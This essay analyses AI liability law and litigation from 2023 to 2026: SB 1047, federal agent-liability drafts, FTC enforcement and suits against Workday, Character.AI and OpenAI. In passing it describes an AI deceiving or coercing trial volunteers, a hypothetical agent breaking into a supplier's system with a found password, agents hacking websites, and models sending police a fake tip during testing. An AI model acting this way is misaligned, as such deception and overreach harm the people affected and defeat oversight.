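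Weil proposes making the company pay earlier, after a near miss. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The company can afford to compensate them, but a system that does this might have done something irreversible if it had been more capable. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the risk the company imposed on everyone else, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness.

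In the numerical example, the firm's expected payment is $990 million less than society's expected loss. If a model that dangerous would cause five near misses on average, charging the firm an extra $198 million for each would make up the difference. A safeguard that halved both the expected number of near misses and the chance of catastrophe would then save the firm about $500 million, so the firm would spend the $50 million.

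The method works less well when near misses are rare. If the model had only a 10% chance of causing one near miss, the extra award would have to be $9.9 billion, which the firm could not pay either. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, because an insurer would charge more to cover a dangerous model or refuse to cover it.

Courts might not accept such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation. An extra $198 million for a $10 million injury would be about 20 times the compensation. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court had upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage.

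Weil's plan depends on people with fairly small injuries suing and winning, so it draws attention to some present harms. It would not help all victims of present harms, because strict liability for a dangerous activity covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. The trial participants would qualify, but an applicant rejected by software that copied old hiring patterns probably would not, because a biased filter does not suggest that a catastrophe is coming.

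### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill about catastrophic harm. It mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent that. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to get yearly outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

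Critical harms under SB 1047 included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight. The bill offered developers no immunity, although Illinois's SB 3444 later used similar language to offer it. SB 1047 would have added duties to existing law, and injured people would have kept all the claims they already had.

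Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the bill's safety duties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. Neither a rejected job applicant nor a teenager's parents could have sued under the bill. Nor could the families of people killed with a nerve agent, but the required protocol and audits would have given these families evidence for a negligence case.

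The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that released the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers to sign the statement, supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for the bill to allow less enforcement before harm occurs. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

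The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the same statement as Hinton and Bengio a year earlier. When a binding bill addressed the danger they had all described, the companies opposed it and the two researchers supported it. This supports the claim that companies resist legal duties. But it counts against treating everyone who warns of extinction as an ally of the companies, because some of the people who give that warning wrote the bill.

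In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Critics of existential-risk framing might have made the same complaint. But AB 2930, a California bill on discriminatory algorithms, had failed in the legislature a month earlier, so the veto did not help applicants rejected by such algorithms.

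### The federal drafts of autumn 2026

The federal proposals followed a summer in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked companies and government websites. On 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on such attacks. He argued that an AI agent is a product and that its makers should be responsible if they build it recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

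Hawley also made a version of the deflection argument. He said that executives admit their product is out of control and then say, "But we're not responsible for it". LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply worried about the cyberattacks already happening. His support for liability is therefore weaker evidence than the backing for SB 1047 of how people who fear extinction view liability.

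The witnesses most associated with catastrophic risk mainly asked for measures other than liability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wanted companies to disclose incident logs and how much computing power they use for control research. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted independent researchers to have employee-level access during development. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made the detailed case for liability. He suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack, with strict liability for serious injury or death.

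Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push at the hearing for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. The Institute for Law & AI had already warned senators, when Chuck Schumer was majority leader, that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse. It suggested that Congress consider strict liability for models that criminals steal or that developers release for anyone to download.

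Three proposals emerged that autumn, none of which had become law by early December.

| Proposal | When a developer would be liable | Ordinary victims who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, Senators Hawley and Murphy | It lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack | People and businesses whose computers an agent attacks |
| CLAIM Act, Rep. Trahan | Its agent harmed someone, even if it took reasonable care | Third parties harmed by agents |
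| SAFE AI Act, Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Its model took an unintended action against a third party | People harmed by a model that someone else was using |

A bill by Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the main federal hacking law. 葉 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that operators would also be liable if they knew their agents would recklessly cause damage, and that state attorneys general could bring cases. A small business could benefit even if the harm were far from catastrophic. But the bill would not help the job applicant, because a biased hiring tool does not hack anyone.

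Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act goes further. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Someone whose savings an agent moved to the wrong account would be an obvious plaintiff. A job applicant rejected by hiring software would have to argue that the software was an agent, that the rejection was the kind of harm the bill covers, and that the model's developer was responsible for what an employer had asked the software to do.

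According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day Trahan released her draft. Trahan was also working on the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the most powerful models. A legislator can evidently work on catastrophic risk and lawsuits in the same month, though her other bills might still have displaced something else.

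*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which combines a new regulator that could block dangerous models with liability for models' unintended actions against third parties. If a third party means somebody other than the user, this liability would not cover a teenage user who came to harm after months of talking to a chatbot. His parents would still need product liability or negligence law. An applicant could argue that they were a third party because someone else was using the software, but the courts would have to decide whether a biased score counts as an "unintended action".

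Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute (2026), the group that organised the pause letter, show how much depends on the drafting. One would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm only, so victims of such harm would not have to prove a defect. The other would have states treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The teenager's parents would then not have to persuade a court that software is a product, which is their first obstacle. According to the institute, a developer could never defend itself under this second bill by saying that its model "acted on its own".

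The second bill is therefore good evidence against the idea that people who fear extinction overlook present victims. But it would not cover hiring software built on a small model, and the law it extends mostly concerns injury and property damage rather than lost jobs.

Congress also has a liability bill that did not depend on fear of extinction. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025 amid concern about chatbots and children, would let individuals sue developers in federal court for defective design and failure to warn, according to the National Law Review. The parents could sue under it directly. The job applicant might struggle to use even this bill, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text concerns harm to a "business or consumer", and an applicant is not clearly either.

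### Who pays when an agent causes damage

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to negotiate lower prices. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's system, changes the price list and scrambles the order records. The supplier loses $300,000. Nobody at the shop told the agent to break in, and its developer had trained it not to.

If an employee had done this, the supplier could sue the shop, because employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit at work. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the shop would be liable. The federal hacking law is hard to apply here because it requires proof of intent, and no human intended the break-in. Stanciuc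 reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something criminal by human standards and leave nobody liable under current law.

The supplier could still claim negligence, arguing that the shop should not have given an agent access to old emails, or that the developer should have blocked the agent from using passwords it found. Each defendant would blame the other, and if both had taken the care that is normal for such a new technology, the supplier might recover nothing. California's AB 316 would stop them from using the defense that the agent acted autonomously, but the supplier would still have to prove that the shop or the developer was careless.

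Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, called it unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Eastland (2026) quotes him in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* and adds that courts have set few precedents on how careful AI companies must be. The Hugging Face hack was simpler in one respect, because OpenAI had both built the agents and set them running.

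Strict liability on the developer, as in Trahan's draft, would give the supplier a clear defendant, but it would also make the developer pay for some recklessness by shops unless it could recover the money from them afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would instead let the supplier collect from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost according to their contributions to the harm. This is better for the supplier, who cannot know which company was more at fault. Other plans would protect developers, such as a federal framework described by The Fulcrum, under which they should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

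### The preference for lawsuits over new rules

The Trump administration has said that the threat of lawsuits will keep AI safe. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents and repair the harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" but did not say what the consequences would be.

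This policy assumes that existing law makes somebody responsible, which is doubtful in the supplier's case. It also assumes that victims find out what happened. The task force said developers were required to report security incidents, but Ohm had told the Senate nine days earlier that no law required AI companies to report when hackers broke into their most advanced models or hostile groups exploited them, according to 葉. Without such a report, the supplier might blame its lost records on an ordinary software fault.

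The policy also depends on the defendant being able to pay, and a firm with $1 billion in assets could not cover a $100 billion disaster. Ohm told the hearing that state injury law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices could adapt to AI agents, though he still wanted Congress to add strict liability.

### Would the rejected applicant gain anything?

A critic can reply that most of these proposals help people hurt by the kind of event they were written to address. SB 1047 concerned mass casualties, the Hawley and Murphy bill concerns hacking, and one of the Future of Life Institute's bills covers only catastrophes. The rejected applicant already has a claim under discrimination law, but federal agencies have stopped bringing cases like his, and a new right to sue over rogue agents does not change that. Legislators could pass all of these bills and describe themselves as tough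 on AI companies without improving his position.

Some proposals could even leave people rejected by ordinary software worse off. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI firms, a power to block unsafe models, and a clause overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty written for frontier models could have replaced the state laws that protect these people. Two days after that report, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to the Senate, which asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Hashim and colleagues note that by December, none of the three main frontier bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

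People worried about catastrophe can answer that some legal changes, such as a general duty of care, help both kinds of plaintiff. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Both the teenager's parents and the families of people killed with a nerve agent could rely on such a duty. It would help the applicant less, because his disparate-impact claim does not require him to prove carelessness.

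Access to evidence would help all of these plaintiffs. The families need the developer's tests for chemical weapons, the parents need its records of how the chatbot handles suicidal users, and the applicant needs the scores that the software gave to older and younger candidates. American plaintiffs usually see such records only if their case survives a motion to dismiss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes proposals to offset this disadvantage by shifting part of the burden of proof to developers and deployers.

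The European Union came close to adopting rules of this sort. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category that includes hiring software. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the harmful output. The Commission's example of someone who would benefit was a person discriminated against in AI-assisted recruitment.

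The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026), Jahangir discussed renewed calls for liability rules with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Europe did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and gives injured people better access to evidence. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the teenager's parents could use it in Europe, but the job applicant could not.

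Congress may soon consider similar changes. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, plan bills on independent testing of advanced AI, consumer protection and possibly company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). If those bills gave plaintiffs access to test results and records only for frontier models, the applicant would still have trouble finding out why the software rejected him.

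## What enforcement and lawsuits since 2023 show

If the deflection argument is right, AI companies should face less liability for present harms than they did in 2023, partly because of existential-risk framing. Liability fell in one large area because federal agencies stopped enforcing some of the law they had promised to enforce. It rose elsewhere because injured people and state governments sued, and judges let some of the most important suits go ahead.

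### The FTC's cases

In 2023 Myers West said, in remarks republished on the AI Now Institute's website, that the straightforward path was to start with existing laws, and that the FTC could in effect create new rules for AI companies by taking them to court. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit, had already asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI. The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had also signed the pause letter, so he evidently saw no conflict between worrying about future models and using consumer law against a current one.

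In July 2023, the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records that included questions about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. Two years later, the agency had not publicly charged the company with anything, and its main AI cases from those years were against other companies.

| Case | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2023 | Amazon kept children's Alexa voice recordings, partly to improve its software, and misled parents about deleting them | $25 million penalty |
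| Rite Aid, December 2023 | The pharmacy chain's facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance |
| DoNotPay, September 2024 | The company sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one | $193,000 payment |
| Three online-store schemes, September 2024 | Sellers falsely promised that AI would help customers earn large incomes | Court orders halting the schemes |
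| Rytr, September 2024 | The company's writing tool could produce fake customer reviews | Ban on the review service, which the FTC lifted in December 2025 |
| IntelliVision, December 2024 | The company had no good evidence that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias, as it claimed | Ban on unsupported claims |
| Workado, April 2025 | The company advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but it scored 53% in a test | Company must have evidence for its claims |

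The FTC and the Justice Department announced the Amazon settlement the day after the extinction statement appeared. None of the cases on the list was about a frontier model, and Amazon was the only very large company among them. The charge against Amazon concerned children's privacy rather than anything its AI had said or decided.

The FTC had simpler reasons for choosing small targets than those a critic might reasonably suspect. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, FTC staff described three of the five September 2024 cases as "oldies but not-so-goodies", meaning deceptive business opportunities of a familiar kind. Customers of such schemes have receipts for the money they lost. The injury is harder to measure when ChatGPT invents a crime about someone, and OpenAI can afford years of litigation.

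### How the Rytr order ended

Rytr sold subscriptions to an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details users had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of drafts. It did not accuse Rytr of posting any reviews, but argued that a company can break the law by supplying a tool for deception. Khan was referring to this kind of responsibility when she wrote about "upstream firms".

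Rytr settled in 2024 and accepted an order that banned it from offering the review service. On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the agency decided the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation and the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers. The second ground came from President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

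Only two commissioners, both Republicans, decided to vacate the FTC's order against Rytr, though the commission has five seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). One of them, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the case when the FTC brought it in September 2024, objecting that the agency was treating a tool as illegal merely because someone might misuse it. The FTC gave nearly the same reason fifteen months later, when it rejected condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Ferguson's view of the law had therefore not changed, but he was now chairman and the colleagues who had outvoted him were gone.

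The reversal also matters for other AI companies. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* tells clients to expect the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair, particularly for products that have both lawful and unlawful uses, as every general-purpose model does. A frontier developer whose customers use its model to write scam emails is therefore less likely to face FTC action than it was in 2024.

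A developer that lies about its own product has gained much less. According to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, the FTC said it would still pursue companies that use AI to break the law or deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Under Ferguson, the agency had already finalised the DoNotPay settlement and brought the Workado case.

The Action Plan offers critics some suggestive evidence, because in it the administration asked for both more tests for dangerous capabilities and less enforcement of consumer law. It told CAISI, the federal testing office, to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and it told the FTC to review its orders. But the plan did not present the tests as a reason for the review. Its stated aim was for America to win a race in AI, and a government with that aim could want both measures without being concerned about extinction.

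### What became of the 2023 guidance

The CFPB withdrew its circular on unexplained loan refusals in May 2025. The EEOC had already deleted its guidance on how employers could check whether hiring software was rejecting one group much more often than another. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC had cited this guidance when it backed Derek Mobley against Workday.

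The Labor Department's 2024 guidance for federal contractors lost its main legal basis even earlier. The guidance applied a 1965 executive order that barred contractors from discriminating, and President Trump revoked that order on his second day back in office as part of a campaign against diversity programmes.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory. The order's stated reason is that the theory pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. That is an old conservative objection, and it would apply equally to a written exam or a height requirement. The order removed the federal enforcement most relevant to biased software, though it was not written for AI.

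It is less clear how much enforcement the order removed. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that even before the order, the EEOC had never sued an employer over its use of AI. The law firm presumably leaves out the iTutorGroup case because the alleged rule only compared dates. By that count, the agency promised to enforce the law against AI, then dropped disparate impact without having brought an AI case of its own.

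Critics can fairly point to that gap, since the talk of extinction was loudest during those two years. But the EEOC usually learns of discrimination when someone files a charge, and people rejected by software rarely know why. The iTutorGroup applicant found out only because she applied again with a different birth date. An applicant screened by a more complicated model could not have run such a simple test.

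### State attorneys general

State officials have taken up some of the enforcement. In July 2025, three months after the executive order, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, without the involvement of any federal agency. She brought a disparate-impact claim, alleging that Earnest's underwriting model produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because it considered the average loan-default rate at an applicant's college. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

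In 2024, Texas used its consumer-protection law against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The attorney general alleged that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy. Pieces denied this and settled without paying a penalty, but agreed to disclose how it measures accuracy. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI over harm to children. Florida has since sued OpenAI and Altman personally, according to a video title in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026).

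Texas, Kentucky and Florida have Republican attorneys general, so the partisan divide over disparate impact does not extend to false advertising or children's safety. But the divide does mean that whether someone rejected by hiring software can get a state official's help may depend on where they live. A Massachusetts official might take up their case, while Texas's AI law would make that difficult for an official there.

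### *Mobley v. Workday*: a software vendor as an employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday's main defence was that it sold software and did not employ or reject anyone. Lin (2024) refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The three federal statutes in the suit, covering race, age and disability, all define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. A company cannot escape the law by handing its hiring decisions to someone else, and Lin held that the outsider who takes over those decisions can be liable too.

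The argument depends on the software doing more than storing applications. Mobley pointed to Workday's website, where the company offered to reduce hiring time by automatically rejecting or advancing candidates. He also said he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, when probably no one was reading résumés. Another employer rejected him for a job whose requirements, he said, matched the contract work he was already doing there. By contrast, Lin thought the maker of an ordinary spreadsheet would not become an agent just because an employer used it to sort applicants.

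She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and of aiding discrimination under California law. That left disparate impact, the theory federal agencies gave up the following year.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally on behalf of applicants nationwide, so Mobley's lawyers could notify other rejected applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join. The ruling did not decide whether the applicants had enough in common to win together. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that some employers could switch the AI features on or off, so Workday can now argue that its AI never scored most of the people who joined.

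In January 2026 Workday also tried to remove the age claim altogether. According to HR Dive, it argued that an earlier California ruling in favor of job applicants was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judge Lin sided with the applicants in March. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, says the practical effect is small.

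The case is still before the trial court more than three years after Mobley filed it, and nobody has proved discrimination. Even so, the 2024 ruling extended a duty concerning present harms to a company that plausibly thought it had none, at a time when the deflection argument implies the opposite should have happened.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*: a chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*.

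Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed earlier chatbots. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that the app was not a product. Judge Anne Conway rejected both arguments for the time being in May 2025. She dismissed only a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

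Conway reached a compromise on whether Character.AI was a product, as Rinkerman (2026) explains in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. She held that it was a product to the extent that Garcia complained about the app's design rather than the ideas in the conversations. American courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products. A Connecticut court had dismissed a suit that blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for a killing, because the alleged harm came from what the game expressed. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a pedestrian blamed its design for a driver hitting him.

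Under that rule, Garcia could sue over characters that insisted they were real people and imitated the pauses of someone typing, but not simply because a character told a dark story. This distinction will be hard to apply, since a chatbot's design affects users mostly through what it writes.

Garcia could also sue for failure to warn. The app stores rated Character.AI suitable for children 12 and over until August 2024, and Garcia said she would have kept her son off it if she had known the dangers.

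Conway let the claims against Google continue as well, partly because of the company's own safety concerns. In 2021 Google had refused to release LaMDA, the founders' earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees, quoting a paper Emily Bender co-wrote, had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Garcia used this to argue that Google knew about the danger when it later supplied Character.AI with computing power. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the judge could not consider at this stage anything Google had done afterwards to correct the problem. The objection is fair, and such an early ruling proves little, but this one does show that internal safety work can increase a company's liability when it identifies the harm that later occurs.

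The ruling's legal weight is limited. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and points out that a defendant cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 without disclosing most of its terms. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree with it. But families suing chatbot companies can now cite a federal ruling in their favour, which they could not do in 2023.

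### *Raine v. OpenAI*: design and warnings

The Raine case tests the argument most directly, because it targets a frontier developer whose chief executive signed the extinction statement. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains the plaintiffs' strict-liability claim that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also claim negligence and a failure to warn. The petition that later grouped their case with others, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the design features at issue: ChatGPT remembered intimate details, mirrored and affirmed users' emotions, imitated human empathy and kept conversations going.

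OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) also says the parents quoted his chats selectively, and points to the company's safeguards for teenagers in distress.

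The rulings in this case so far have been about procedure, and no court has published one on whether ChatGPT's design was defective. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate the Raines' suit with eleven others. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. Coordination saves work and avoids contradictory rulings, but it froze every case until a new judge took over. During that time, OpenAI could not challenge the complaints, and the families could not ask a judge to make the company hand over more evidence.

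Six months later, the court was still choosing lead lawyers. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed four lead counsel and told the plaintiffs' lawyers to avoid "undue disagreement or delay". In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to join these cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness.

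In April, a federal judge declined to pause a suit against OpenAI over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, while a state court hears a related case about her death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In May, the family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that the company helped the gunman plan the attack.

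Fear about AI's future has somewhat helped these plaintiffs. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch its GPT-4o model ahead of Google. They also cite the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had helped lead its research on controlling superintelligent AI, the day after the launch. Rinkerman summarises the Florida State complaint as alleging that OpenAI rushed its product out while "fully aware of the likelihood of harm to humanity". Such material may help persuade a jury that the company knew its products could be dangerous and hurried anyway, but it will not prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

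### When the defendant goes bankrupt

A valid legal claim is worth little if the company cannot pay it. Futurism reported that Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and injured people then usually share what remains with other creditors. A buyer can generally take the bankrupt company's assets without its debts. If five families each had a valid claim for $20 million and the entire $32 million went to them, each would receive $6.4 million. In practice, they would probably receive less unless the company had insurance.

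The service is meant to continue under its new owner, but the company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, so states were still able to press for some protection after the company could no longer pay.

Claims over a handful of ordinary deaths can therefore exhaust a small company's funds, just as a catastrophe could exhaust a large company's. For families whose claims a small company can't pay, the most valuable part of Conway's ruling may be that it lets them sue Google, which has plenty of money, as a supplier if they can prove its role. Compulsory insurance, which Weil proposed for catastrophes, would also help them.

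### Europe's two directives

Europe strengthened one planned form of liability and weakened another. In February 2025, the European Commission listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider whether to try another approach.

The timing suggests that competitiveness also mattered. The Commission was cutting back its rules to help European companies, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied that American pressure was the reason. Industry groups had lobbied against the directive. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. The official reason did not involve catastrophic risk, and deadlock is a plausible explanation, since the directive had made little progress in more than two years.

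The new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985 and extends to software, did become law in late 2024. It makes the maker strictly liable for a defect that kills or injures someone, including by causing medically recognised psychological harm. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can make a similar presumption when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult.

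The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot released before then remains under the old rules unless its maker changes it substantially.

Tran reads the two directives together as a sign that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for victims to get evidence. She also describes a problem that evidence rules don't solve. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives harmful advice, a patient can probably find the local company but may struggle to hold the American developer responsible. The new European directive partly solves this by letting victims sue an importer or representative in the EU when the manufacturer is elsewhere.

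### Which causes fit the changes

| Change in liability | Most likely causes | Sign that existential-risk framing helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Fell:** federal disparate-impact enforcement | Change of government; long-standing opposition to the theory | None in the stated reasons |
| **Fell:** FTC action against makers of tools that others misuse | Change of government; competitiveness | Only that the AI Action Plan also asked for frontier testing |
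| **Fell:** Europe's planned rules on proving fault | Deadlock; competitiveness; perhaps lobbying | None in the stated reasons |
| **Rose:** suits over chatbots and suicide | Users' deaths; lawyers with experience of suing social media companies | It may have helped plaintiffs slightly |
| **Rose:** hiring vendors' exposure | Mobley's suit and the wording of old statutes | None |
| **Rose:** state enforcement | Children's safety; state officials' own priorities; federal retreat | None in these cases |
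| **Rose:** Europe's product law | Rules from 1985 that did not clearly cover software | None |

A change of government explains why American enforcement declined and when. The FTC kept bringing cases through 2024, and the agencies pulled back in 2025 under an administration far less interested in catastrophic risk.

Competitiveness is the best second explanation, because officials in Washington and Brussels gave it as a reason. The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. Companies and their trade groups wanted much of what happened, but opposition to disparate impact is older than the AI industry, and Ferguson would probably have voted against the Rytr order without being lobbied.

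Existential-risk framing could still have had an indirect effect if, as AI Now argues, it encourages the race with China. The AI Action Plan is consistent with that, but equally consistent with officials wanting to win a valuable market.

Court records are better evidence about legal defences than about politics. Workday said it was a vendor, Character.AI invoked free speech, and OpenAI disputed what caused a death. None of them argued that it should be excused because it was protecting the world from catastrophe, and it is hard to see how that argument would have worked. These three cases therefore do not support Osborne's claim that AI companies are treated like national-security actors.

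The records are much less informative about cases that nobody brought. The public does not know why the FTC never charged OpenAI after demanding its documents in 2023. The staff may have found too little evidence, or lacked the time and money to take on such a large company. Or senior officials may have been reluctant to sue a company that was then negotiating safety commitments with the White House. The last explanation would be an example of deflection, but people outside the agency could not distinguish it from the others.
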